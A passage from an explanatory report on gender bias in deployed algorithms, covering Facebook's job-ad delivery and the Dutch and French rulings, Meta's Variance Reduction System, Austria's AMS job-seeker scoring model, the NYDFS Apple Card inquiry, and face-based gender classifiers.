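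On Facebook, all nine runs, three for each kind of job, showed a significant gap. Each time, the ad for the employer or industry with more women reached the more female audience. For the sales jobs, Z was 11 or more. On LinkedIn, only one of nine runs crossed the significance threshold, and it barely did so. With nine tests, there is about a 37% chance of at least one false positive.

The LinkedIn result is less certain than the Facebook one. LinkedIn doesn't report the sex of an advert's audience, so the researchers targeted only men in half of North Carolina's counties and only women in the other half, then inferred viewers' sex from their location. LinkedIn withheld the county for between 31% and 43% of the showings they examined. The test could have missed a small skew, though probably not one as large as Facebook's.

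Imana and colleagues had asked Facebook to find likely applicants with these adverts, so Facebook could have said that it was only doing what the advertiser wanted. They therefore ran the adverts again with the goal of reaching as many people as possible. The gaps shrank but were still significant in seven of the nine runs. The advertiser's choice of goal appears to add to the skew, but it isn't the only source.

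### Real vacancies in Europe and beyond

The American experiments were careful but small. Campaigners ran simpler tests in other countries and found larger gaps. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* describes adverts for real vacancies, targeted only by area. In Germany, Facebook showed an advert for truck drivers to 4,864 men and 386 women, and an advert for childcare workers to 6,456 women and 258 men.

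Global Witness, a campaign organisation based in Britain, first tested Facebook's delivery of job adverts there. Men made up 96% of the people who saw its advert for mechanics and 75% of those who saw the one for pilots. Women made up 95% of the people who saw the advert for nursery nurses and 77% of those who saw the one for psychologists.

In 2022 and 2023 it extended the work to six countries: the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, France, Ireland, India and South Africa. It took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, gave them neutral words and pictures, and paid Facebook to show them. HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* reports that, in the combined results, 91% of the people who saw the mechanic adverts were men and 79% of those who saw the preschool teacher adverts were women.

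These tests found a large skew for ordinary vacancies, and it wasn't confined to the United States. They did not control for qualifications, so they can't show how much of the gap was unjustified.

### Do likely clicks justify the gap?

Facebook told Global Witness that its system tries to show people the adverts "they will be most interested in". This defence has some force, because showing an advert to people who would never apply wastes the employer's money. If far more men than women want to be mechanics, a garage with $50 to spend may well get more applications from a mostly male audience.

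But predicted interest can't explain every gap. In Lambrecht and Tucker's test, fewer women than men saw the adverts, although women were more likely to click on them. Ali and colleagues also swapped the bodybuilding and cosmetics pictures about six and a half hours into a run. Within an hour the sex ratios of the audiences had reversed, while men's and women's click rates did not change significantly. Facebook was evidently relying on a prediction based on the picture rather than on responses to that advert. The prediction may have been accurate on average, since it was presumably based on millions of earlier clicks, but outsiders can't compare Facebook's predictions with the results.

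Even accurate predictions don't justify gaps this large. Each auction has a single winner, so a modest difference in average interest can keep an advert from nearly all women, including those who would have applied, as in the garage example. The same kind of feedback that skewed the bookshop's sales records can then make the gap harder to correct.

Clicking on an advert is different from being suited to the job. The paired adverts controlled for qualifications but not for preferences, so women may have been more interested in Instacart than in Domino's. Imana and colleagues argue that such a preference would not help the platform legally, because it is unrelated to who can do the work. US courts have not settled this question. Lawyers also disagree about whether an American platform can be held liable at all, because a federal law, Section 230, protects websites from liability for advertisers'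 content but may not cover a skew produced by the platform's own software.

These experiments show that women and men got unequal access to information about jobs, which is itself an allocative harm. None of them tracked whether people applied for or were offered jobs, so it is unknown how many jobs people missed because of the unequal access.

### The Dutch decision

The Global Witness tests led to complaints to the data protection authority and the equality body in both the Netherlands and France. The Dutch equality body, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, decided first. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, had brought that complaint in 2023, alleging discrimination by gender and age. The Institute published its decision, Opinion 2025-17, on 18 February 2025.

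Meta Ireland, the subsidiary that runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it, but the Institute went ahead with the case. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the Institute classed showing job adverts as a service under Dutch equal treatment law, which forbids service providers from discriminating by gender.

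The burden of proof largely decided the outcome. The complainants did not need to see inside the algorithm, because the Institute accepted that the Global Witness tests were enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination. Meta then had to rebut that presumption and failed, although it was in the best position to do so as the only party with the code and the data. This is why a legal complaint could succeed with tests that would not have satisfied Imana and colleagues.

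MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that Meta acknowledged that gender can be part of its algorithm's data, and did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. In an October 2026 interview, Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann said Meta accepted at the hearing that the algorithm uses gender, age, interests and location to decide who sees which advert. Bannor represents one side, but both accounts say Meta acknowledged that the algorithm can use gender.

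The Institute found prohibited indirect discrimination by gender, since the same software selects adverts for everyone but disadvantages one sex or the other depending on the job. It also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds, and that Meta had not shown that it did either. The Institute did not uphold the complainants' claim of age discrimination, although Bannor says their tests found that adverts reached some age groups more than others.

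HCAMag reported that the Institute had ordered Meta to change the algorithm. That overstates its power, because its opinions are not legally binding.

### The French decision

The French complaint came from two women's organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, working with Global Witness. On 10 October 2025, the Défenseur des droits, an independent public body that handles discrimination complaints, ruled that the system treats Facebook users "differently because of their gender" and that this is indirect discrimination.

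It is a little odd that both bodies found indirect discrimination, since treating people differently because of their gender sounds like direct discrimination. The distinction matters because the law allows far fewer excuses for direct discrimination. Meta's admission that gender can be one of the algorithm's inputs might have supported that more serious finding.

The French rights watchdog recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make the display of job adverts non-discriminatory, according to LexisNexis' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog’s ruling against algorithm*. The companies had three months to act, according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Meta rejected the decision in November and said it was assessing its options.

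In the United States, Real Women in Trucking filed an equivalent complaint in December 2022, as a class charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. According to Gupta Wessler's *Women truck drivers file complaint against Meta for algorithmic discrimination* (2022), the charge accuses Meta of routinely discriminating against women and older people when it delivers job adverts. This remains an allegation, and the agency is less likely to help now that it has retreated from disparate impact cases.

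### Restricting what advertisers can choose

Meta has usually answered critics by saying that it doesn't let employers target job adverts by gender. It introduced this restriction in the United States to settle lawsuits by civil rights groups. Advertisers of jobs, housing and credit can no longer select people by age, gender or postal code. Meta later extended the rule to Canada and the European Union.

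The restriction addresses deliberate exclusion by advertisers. Before it applied in Britain, Global Witness submitted job adverts that deliberately excluded women, and Facebook approved them, though Global Witness withdrew them before anyone saw them. But the restriction does nothing about how Facebook delivers adverts. In every experiment described above, the advertiser had targeted both sexes, and the 2021 audit found gaps in delivery after the American restriction was in force.

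### The Variance Reduction System

In 2022 the US Justice Department settled a housing discrimination case against Meta, which agreed to change how it delivers adverts by building the Variance Reduction System. This software compares the people who see an advert with the people who could have seen it, and adjusts the bids to make the two groups more alike.

The comparison starts with everyone in the targeted audience who saw any advert on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The system adds up all the adverts these people saw and works out what share of the showings went to each sex. Suppose that 45% went to men and 55% to women, but a particular advert has so far gone to men 70% of the time and women 30% of the time. The variance is half the sum of the two differences:

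½ × (|0.45 − 0.70| + |0.55 − 0.30|) = 0.25

A quarter of the showings would therefore have to move from men to women to match the target. The system raises or lowers the advert's bids in later auctions to reduce the difference. Meta uses the gender that users report to calculate the variance, but the part of the system that changes the bids doesn't receive any individual's gender.

The settlement required 91.7% of housing adverts shown at least 1,000 times to have a gender variance of 10% or less, and 84.5% to have a variance of 5% or less. Every four months Meta reported its figures to an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and paid with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse repeated the calculations and compared the results with the targets. It had no access to Meta's internal data and ran no adverts of its own, so it could confirm that Meta's figures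 met the targets but not that the figures were correct.

Imana and colleagues' 2025 evaluation was the first independent test of the system. They ran the same adverts with and without a housing label, which switches the system on, in 36 paired comparisons. The system clearly worked for race, reducing the variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 comparisons. The gender results are less informative because the variance was already under 5% without it in 15 of 18 comparisons.

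Meta voluntarily extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit but published no targets for them. The researchers took a hair-product advert that Facebook tends to show to Black women and ran it under different labels. With no label, 60–65% of the audience was Black. The share fell to 43–44% with the housing label, close to the researchers' estimate of the target, but only to 55–60% with the employment and credit labels. The variance for those two stayed above 10%, the limit for housing. The researchers tested one advert and measured race rather than gender, so the result is indirect evidence about women and job adverts. Still, it gives little reason to think that the voluntary version solves the problem.

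Another weakness is that the design counts showings rather than people, so an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would score as equal. It also gives every advert above the minimum size the same weight towards the targets, whether it has a thousand showings or a million. Meta could therefore meet the targets with small campaigns and leave the largest ones skewed, though there is no evidence that it did so.

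With Meta's system for fairer delivery on, the adverts reached about 10% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by about 12%. In four of six comparisons with the hair advert, both groups saw less of it than they did with the system off. This is the best support for Meta's defence, since it shows that evening out an audience can leave fewer people informed. But the researchers also tried dividing an advert's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost less, so much of the lost reach and added cost came from the way Meta chose to comply.

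### What has changed in Europe

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that Meta has changed how it delivers job adverts in Europe, or that it uses the Variance Reduction System there. The Défenseur des droits' three-month deadline passed in early 2026. In the October interview, Anadolu mentioned Meta's restriction on targeting in the EU but reported no change to the algorithm.

After the Dutch decision, Bureau Clara Wichmann and Global Witness said they were considering their next steps and were willing to work with Meta on a fairer system. If Meta declines, they would need a court, or a regulator with stronger powers than the two equality bodies, to make it change the system.

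## Austria's scoring of unemployed people

In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned the public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), from using software that estimated each unemployed person's chance of finding work. The Dutch and French equality bodies lacked the power to impose such a ban. The main version of the software's model gave women lower scores than men with the same record.

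The idea dates from around 2015. According to Bachberger-Strolz, in *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, unemployment was rising faster than the budget for getting people back to work, and officials debated how to target the money better. AMS piloted the software from 2018 and planned to make it compulsory for its advisers on 1 January 2021. The ban came before that date, so the model never governed decisions nationwide and counts as a trial. It is unclear how many people received different support because of the pilot.

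### How the model works

The model is a logistic regression, a standard statistical technique that is very simple compared with today's AI. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter fitted it to records of people who were unemployed in 2015 and 2016 (*Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, 2018). The model estimates each person's short-term chance of getting at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months, and their long-term chance of getting at least 180 days of work in the next two years. These chances determine the person's group.

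| Group | Rule | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | Short-term chance above 66% | Fewer programmes |
| Middle | Everyone else | Most of AMS's training and other programmes |
| Low | Long-term chance below 25% | Outside providers instead of AMS's own programmes |

The descriptions of support come from *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025). AMS assumed that people in the high group would mostly find work on their own. The adviser was supposed to discuss the result with the job-seeker and make the final decision, partly because the model has no information on motivation, debt, addiction or housing.

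Holl and colleagues published the equation for the short-term chance at the start of a spell of unemployment. It begins with a constant of 0.10 and adds a weight for each characteristic that applies. These are some of the weights:

| Characteristic | Weight |
|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Care duties (women only) | −0.15 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Completed apprenticeship | +0.28 |
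| Production job rather than service job | +0.17 |
| In work for less than 75% of the past four years | −0.74 |
| Unemployment in one of the past four years | +0.65 |
| Unemployment in three or four of the past four years | +1.98 |

The deduction for being a woman is a fifth of the one for being 50 or over. The largest weight raises the scores of people who have been unemployed repeatedly, presumably because many of them are seasonal workers who soon return to their jobs.

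The care deduction applies only to women, so a single father's score is the same as a childless man's. The size of the final results table confirms this. The nine characteristics would produce 108,000 combinations if men could also have care duties, but the table has 81,000 rows.

### The same record for a man and a woman

Take an Austrian man under 30 who left school at the minimum age and works in services, in a district with a good labour market. He has had a job for most of the past four years, apart from one short spell of unemployment. His score is 0.10 + 0.65 = 0.75. The model converts a score into a chance with this formula:

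chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

This gives him a 68% chance, which puts him in the high group.

A woman with the same record who also has care duties scores 0.14 + 0.15 = 0.29 lower. The man's odds, meaning his chance of success divided by his chance of failure, are 0.68 / 0.32 = 2.125. Subtracting 0.29 from the score multiplies the odds by e^(−0.29), or about 0.75, so hers are about 1.59. That corresponds to a chance of 1.59 / 2.59, or 61%, which puts her in the middle group. A woman without care duties would have a 65% chance, which is also just too low for the high group.

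The woman can therefore get more support than the man. AMS could consider her for an expensive training course, for example, while it expects him to manage with little help. But she is at a disadvantage because the adviser starts the conversation with a lower estimate of her prospects.

These figures show the direction and rough size of the effect, not anyone's exact score. The equation covers only people with complete records for the previous four years, and AMS had separate versions for young people, recent migrants and people with interrupted careers. Achterhold and colleagues add that the equation simplifies the procedure AMS used, which sorted past cases into groups with the same characteristics.

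### The dispute over the weights

AMS said the deductions only describe the labour market and help the agency direct support to women. If women find work less often than men with similar records, a model that leaves this out will overestimate their chances, put more of them in the high group and leave them with less help. The social affairs ministry (BMASGK) also stressed in its leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019) that AMS still had a duty to even out inequalities in the labour market, for instance through training and subsidised jobs.

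Critics objected to a public body using these patterns at all. Allhutter and colleagues (2020) argued in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* that the model turns past discrimination into a reason for different treatment. If employers in 2015 rejected mothers because they were mothers, the records reflect this, and the model lowers the score of every mother who registers later. Kayser-Bril (2019) wrote in *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* that the system was very likely illegal under anti-discrimination law.

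AMS's model took gender as an input and gave it a published weight, whereas Amazon's tool picked up gender only through proxies. That makes direct discrimination look easier to show here, but a finding would require worse treatment, and a lower score doesn't always lead to that. In the example above, the man could complain that he gets less help because of his sex.

Deleting the gender field would not clearly help women either. Men and women with the same record would then get the same score, somewhere between their current ones, so some women would move up into the high group and lose support.

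### Which group women end up in

Holl and colleagues report how the model sorted about 440,000 cases with complete records at the start of unemployment. Each middle figure here is the total minus the other two figures.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High | 39% | 21% |
| Middle | 58% | 74% |
| Low | 3% | 5% |

AMS has a good argument on these figures, because a much larger share of women than of men lands in the group that gets the most support. The two deductions probably explain only a small part of the difference, since they only affect the grouping of women who are already close to the boundary. A woman with care duties drops out of the high group if a man with her record would have a chance between 66% and about 72%. Work history and type of job probably account for most of the rest.

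By one measure, the model was also about equally reliable for both sexes. Of the people it placed in the high group, 80% of both the men and the women found enough work to meet the short-term target. In the low group, it correctly predicted failure for 85% of the men and 84% of the women, so about one woman in six found enough work despite the prediction.

AMS's argument is much weaker at the lower boundary, where a deduction can make a woman lose support. The document doesn't give the equation for the long-term chance. If it has the same two deductions, a man with a 28% chance would be in the middle group, while a woman with care duties and the same record would have a chance of about 23% and be in the low group. She would lose access to AMS's own programmes because mothers are treated badly in the labour market, as the critics feared.

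Few people are near this boundary when they first register, but many more are later. After 12 months of unemployment, 45% of cases with complete records fell below the 25% line, and after 24 months 65% did. Interrupted careers have a similar effect. The model put 29% of about 8,000 such cases in Vienna in the low group from the start, and none in the high group. Holl and colleagues give people returning to work as a typical example of an interrupted career. Many of these people are presumably mothers, but the paper doesn't split these figures by sex.

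*Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation by the Austrian research institute WIFO, found no systematic evidence that the programmes work less well for people with low predicted chances than for people with middling ones. Moving money from the low group to the middle group would not have brought the efficiency gains that AMS expected. A woman whom the deduction pushed into the low group would therefore have lost useful support.

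If AMS wanted to compensate women for a worse labour market, giving them a lower score was a clumsy way to do it, because it helps women with good prospects and can harm those with the worst.

### A test on young job-seekers

Achterhold and colleagues were the first outside AMS to test the model's fairness on real people. They had survey and employment records for 678 people under 25 who registered as job-seekers in Vienna in 2014, before the model existed. They rebuilt the version for young adults from its published weights and compared its predictions with what happened to about 200 of these people. AMS could not send anyone this young to outside providers, so there were only two groups, high and middle.

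This version gives women a weight of +0.20 and deducts 1.05 for care duties. A young woman without children therefore scores higher than a young man with the same record, and a young mother scores much lower.

A higher score is a disadvantage here because people in the high group receive less support. Women in the test found work more often than men, by 9 percentage points, but the model exaggerated this difference and put women in the high group more often by 19 points. Among people who did not find enough work, it also wrongly placed women in the high group more often than men, again by 19 points. Those women would have received less support although they needed it.

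The model was not very accurate for anyone. It misclassified a third of the young people, and half of those it placed in the high group did not find enough work. That group contained only about 20 people in the test, so the size of the gender gap is uncertain. The job-seekers had also received ordinary help from AMS advisers, which could have affected who found work. Achterhold and colleagues suggest that young women may do better on the short-term target because they take more short-term jobs, in which case a good score would be weak evidence of good long-term prospects.

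The researchers then adjusted the predictions to make the error rates for men and women about equal. The gap in wrongful high placements shrank from 19 points to 4, and overall accuracy fell only from 67% to 64%. However, only 38% of the people the corrected model placed in the high group found enough work, compared with 50% before. The correction also treats men's and women's scores differently, so an agency using it would still be taking gender into account.

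### From the 2020 ban to the 2025 ruling

The legal case was about data protection, and none of this decided it. The authority's order of 16 August 2020 banned the processing from 1 January 2021 unless AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The main reasons were that the law governing AMS set out its tasks but did not authorise this kind of profiling, and that the scores could amount to automated decisions, which Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation largely forbids. AMS had told its advisers to make the final decision, but the authority thought some might simply accept the score.

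AMS appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban on 18 December 2020. It held that existing law let AMS use the data and that the advisers, not the software, made the decisions. The authority appealed in turn.

On 21 December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), agreed with AMS on the first point but not the second. Two weeks earlier, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score when they choose whom to accept. By the same reasoning, Article 22 could apply to AMS even though an adviser had the last word, depending on how strongly the score determined a person's group. The lower court had not established this, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set aside the lower court's judgment and the case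 went back.

The Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS again on 1 September 2025. It found that advisers always interviewed job-seekers before assessing their chances. PPC Land reports that the advisers were trained to make their own assessments and explicitly allowed to correct the score. The court did not allow an ordinary appeal. The authority could still file an extraordinary appeal, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025).

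The ruling clears AMS of breaking data protection law but doesn't settle whether the deductions for women were discriminatory. It also relies on advisers using their freedom to override the software's score. The authority had warned that shorter appointments would make advisers more likely to accept the score, and because compulsory use never began, nobody knows how often they would have corrected it.

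AMS had no tool left to use by the time of the decision, although Eurofound describes the decision as supporting the tool's "continued use". The ban had also covered storing the data, and AMS deleted everything connected with the project in autumn 2020. Its head, Johannes Kopf, put the loss at around €2.5 million, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Kopf said AMS would not revive the model and that anyone building one today would probably use AI instead of regression. With AI, outsiders would find it much harder to spot a deduction like the 0.14.

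## Apple Card: an accusation the regulator did not uphold

AMS published its model's weights, so anyone could see the deduction for women, but Apple Card customers had no such equation to check. Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the credit card in August 2019, and Goldman used software to decide whom to accept and how much each person could borrow. Millions of Americans applied in the first few months. By November, some of them were accusing the software of bias against women.

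### The complaints of November 2019

On 7 November the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's "black box algorithm" had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property jointly. Telford (2019) reported in the Washington Post that Hansson's wife had the higher credit score but could not get her limit raised.

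His wife, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson (2019), wrote in *About the Apple Card* that her US credit history was far longer than her husband's, and that she had no debts and had never paid late. When she asked for an explanation, staff told her, "It's just the algorithm."

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak then said his limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Apple gets in trouble over the ‘sexism’ of its new Apple Card* (2019). Other customers posted similar stories, but people whose wives had higher limits had no reason to post. Journalist Jen Wieczner reported the opposite case in *The Apple Card’s Algorithm Goes Both Ways on Women’s Credit Limits* (Wieczner and Morris, 2019). Her limit was $20,000 and her husband's was $7,500, although their credit scores were almost identical.

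Goldman replied that it never based decisions on gender. Carey Halio, the head of its US bank, wrote that Goldman does "not know your gender or marital status" when you apply. Halio said many of the people with surprisingly low limits had been using supplementary cards on a spouse's account, which left them with little credit history of their own. 9to5Mac reported that Goldman had also worked with an outside party to check its process for unintended bias.

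A lender that doesn't know an applicant's gender has a good answer to a charge of direct discrimination, but its credit model could still score women lower through proxies, as Amazon's résumé scorer did. David Heinemeier Hansson was alleging indirect discrimination. Banking Dive quotes him: "It's not a gender-discrimination intent but it is a gender-discrimination outcome." Linda Lacewell, who ran the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), the state's bank regulator, said that the state's discrimination law covers algorithms too. Her department opened an inquiry within days.

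### What the regulator examined

NYDFS published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021, after reading several thousand pages of records, interviewing people who had complained, and obtaining Goldman's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. The data ran from the card's launch to the first complaints.

The department's statisticians used regression, which estimates how much each characteristic affects a result when the others stay the same. They did not publish their equation, but a simple version would look like this:

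limit = a + b × credit score + c × income + d × woman

"Woman" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and the analyst chooses the numbers a, b, c and d to fit the data as closely as possible. If d is −500, women get a credit limit $500 lower than men with the same score and income. If d is close to zero, their limits are about the same.

NYDFS concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of disparate impact, no policy of giving women lower limits and no sign that Goldman had deliberately judged them by a different standard. It also asked Goldman to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department. Each time, the bank could point to lawful factors, such as the person's income, debts, missed payments or use of existing credit.

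This is far better evidence than a collection of tweets. But NYDFS published neither the regression results nor the overall difference between men's and women's credit limits, so outsiders can't tell how close to zero its version of d was.

### Why spouses got different limits

Many people who complained believed that couples who share their finances are entitled to the same credit terms, which NYDFS calls a common misconception. Lenders look at each person's own credit history, and the spouses in these cases typically had different credit scores and histories. Sometimes only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had only one.

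The Apple Card made the difference more visible. It offered no joint accounts and didn't let customers add an authorised user, someone who can spend on the account without being the borrower. A husband and wife who both wanted the card had to apply separately, so each saw the bank's individual assessment of them.

In an invented example, Paul and Ruth have $200,000 in a joint savings account and own their house together, but only Paul signed the mortgage. A bank starts every applicant with a $2,000 credit limit, then adds $4,000 for a mortgage in the applicant's name and $3,000 for each credit card in their name. It ignores savings and cards on which the applicant is only an authorised user.

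| | Paul | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Joint savings of $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Mortgage in own name | $4,000 | $0 |
| Cards in own name | $9,000 (three cards) | $3,000 (one card) |
| Authorised user on spouse's cards | $0 | $0 |
| Credit limit | $15,000 | $5,000 |

Paul's limit is three times Ruth's, although they are equally rich and sex is not a factor in the rule. If Ruth had signed the mortgage and opened the three cards, she would have the $15,000 limit.

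This explanation fits most of the complaints better than it fits the first one. Jamie Heinemeier Hansson said she had the longer American credit history and the higher score. NYDFS doesn't give the reasons for her limit, and the score was only one of the things Goldman considered, so there may have been a lawful reason that the public never learned. (It probably wasn't just that she had no salary, since the application form told people to include income from a spouse.)

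Within days, after a second review, Goldman also raised the limits of Jamie Heinemeier Hansson and Wozniak's wife to match their husbands'. Either the original limits were lower than they needed to be, or the bank gave way to bad publicity. Heinemeier Hansson suspected it was the publicity and wrote of the "guilt of my ridiculous privilege".

### Testing a lender that doesn't record gender

If Goldman didn't know which applicants were women, someone had to work that out before comparing them with men. NYDFS doesn't explain how it did this. The problem is common in lending because the federal credit rules, known as Regulation B, limit the collection of information about traits such as sex. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) explains that auditors usually predict the missing trait from information they do have, and that the federal consumer finance regulator has done this for race.

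The obvious clue to gender is a person's first name. An auditor looks up how often each name belongs to a woman, then labels everyone whose name is above some cut-off as female. This method labels nearly every Mary correctly but mislabels many people called Taylor or Jordan.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for a card, and the bank accepts 50% of the women and 60% of the men, a true gap of 10 percentage points. An auditor mislabels 100 of the women as men and 100 of the men as women. If the bank accepted the mislabelled men at the same rate as other men, the gap the auditor measures depends on how many of the mislabelled women it accepted.

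| Acceptance rate of the 100 mislabelled women | People labelled women | People labelled men | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, like women in general | 51% | 59% | 8 points |
| 20% | 54% | 56% | 2 points |
| 90% | 47% | 63% | 16 points |

Random mistakes mix the two groups and shrink the measured gap a little, as in the top row. Mistakes correlated with creditworthiness can distort it much more. For example, if unisex names are more common among young women, and young women have short credit histories, the auditor could miss most of a real gap.

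*Fairness Under Unawareness* found that the error is also sensitive to the cut-off. A strict cut-off leaves out everyone with an ambiguous name, which reduces the number of wrong labels but distorts the result if those people differ from the rest.

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) goes further and shows that such clues alone are generally not enough to determine the true disparity. Suppose an auditor sees the 51% and 59% in the top row and knows only that one label in ten is wrong. If all the mislabelled men were accepted and all the mislabelled women rejected, the true gap would be 28 points in men's favour. In the reverse case, it would be 12 points in women's favour. Both extremes are very unlikely, but an auditor who reports "8 points" without a range claims more than the data can show.

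If NYDFS did rely on names, this probably isn't a strong reason to doubt its conclusion. First names indicate most people's sex fairly well, and labelling errors could hide a large gap only if the mislabelled applicants were very different from everyone else. Still, the department could have removed the doubt by describing its method. Names don't indicate sexual orientation or transgender status, although New York law also forbids lenders to discriminate on those grounds.

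### What the finding leaves open

A larger problem is that what the regression measures depends on which variables it includes. Suppose there are 100 couples like Paul and Ruth. In 80 of them the husband has the mortgage and the three cards, and in the other 20 the wife does. The men's average limit is $13,000 and the women's is $7,000. A regression that includes mortgages and cards finds no gap, because a woman with Paul's record gets the same limit as Paul. If the regression omits them, d is −$6,000.

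Both results are correct. The law allows lenders to base terms on real differences in creditworthiness, so the zero matters more in a legal case, provided that the mortgages and cards do predict who repays. But women in this example would notice the $6,000. NYDFS's conclusion about applicants with equivalent records could be true whether the overall gap between men and women was large or nonexistent, and NYDFS didn't say in its report which it was.

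The department's report acknowledges that lawful credit scoring "can reflect and perpetuate societal inequality", and that women in the United States still generally qualify for less credit than white men, and at higher cost. Before Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the 1970s, women typically needed a man to co-sign for credit. Lenders test new models on past lending data, which can carry this historical bias into new software.

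The people who complained were also not typical of those who suffer most from it. NYDFS notes that they were surprised because they had generally had little trouble getting credit before. A woman who has just left a marriage in which every account was in her husband's name is in a much worse position, and is less likely to have a large Twitter following to help publicize her complaint.

Goldman tried to get around thin credit files by letting some applicants it would otherwise have rejected share their history of buying Apple devices. Those it accepted got a credit limit of at most $2,500. Goldman ended the programme after deciding that the extra data didn't make its predictions more accurate.

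### Criticism of the service

NYDFS was more critical of how the companies had treated their customers. Federal law required lenders to explain a refusal but not a low limit, so Goldman had no legal duty to explain Jamie Heinemeier Hansson's limit to her. But it could explain its decisions when the regulator asked, which makes its failure to explain them to customers harder to excuse. Customers also had to wait six months before they could appeal their limit. The department blamed these problems partly on internal deadlines and a rush to launch, which left the bank unprepared for results that would surprise people.

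Goldman dropped the six-month wait in November 2019, and Apple's website now describes the data behind the decisions. In June 2020 the companies started Path to Apple Card, which gives rejected applicants steps to follow, such as paying down debt. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card. The program does little for someone like Ruth, whom the bank accepted but gave a low limit. The companies' plan to let families share an account was more relevant to the original complaint. DP Tribune's *New York’s Department of Financial Services says Apple Card program didn’t violate* described that plan as under way in March 2021.

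The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) later fined Goldman $45 million over the card. The CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA* shows that the case concerned misleading information about instalment plans and refunds, not gender.

### The law since 2021

A customer with the same complaint today would have a weaker case under federal rules. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test", its term for disparate impact, from Regulation B and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise such claims (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The same rule stops lenders from using sex as a criterion for special credit programmes, which removes one way to help women with short credit histories. On 1 May the bureau also removed LGBTQ ownership from its rules on small-business loan data, so bias against LGBTQ owners will be harder to measure.

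The April rule took effect on 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Act. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two civil rights and community groups sued in October to overturn the changes. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second such case.

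On the day the CFPB published its rule, NYDFS wrote to remind the lenders it regulates that credit decisions with a disparate impact may still be unlawful under New York law (Orrick, 2026). An inquiry like the one into the Apple Card therefore remains possible in the state.

The 2021 finding will soon be of little use for judging the card itself. It covers Goldman's decisions in the first three months, and EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Plans Card Succession as Allison Beer Prepares to Leave* reported in November 2026 that JPMorgan Chase was preparing to take over as the issuer.

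## Commercial software that reads gender from a face

In the late 2010s, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and several smaller companies sold software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Their customers were mainly developers, who sent pictures to the service and used the results in their own products. In March 2019, for example, some ticket machines in Berlin used such software to give women a discount for International Women's Day, according to VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software*.

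Anyone could buy these products, so they count as deployed systems. But the researchers who tested them used photographs they had collected themselves, and nobody has counted how many people lost a discount or anything else because of a wrong label.

### How a gender classifier works

The software first finds a face in the picture, then converts the face into a list of numbers that describe features such as the shape of the eyes, cheeks and lips. Its developers trained it on many photographs that people had labelled male or female, so it has learned which patterns of numbers tend to go with each label. It uses these patterns to calculate a probability for each label and returns the more probable one. Some services also return that probability as a confidence score.

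The two probabilities add up to 100%, so the winning label always has at least 50%, however unclear the picture. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) describes a photograph of a young woman standing next to a statue. The American service Clarifai rated her 50.0002% likely to be female and 49.997% likely to be male. An app that reads only the label would treat this near-tie as a definite "female". Some services, including Microsoft's, gave no score, so their customers couldn't tell a near-tie from a clear case.

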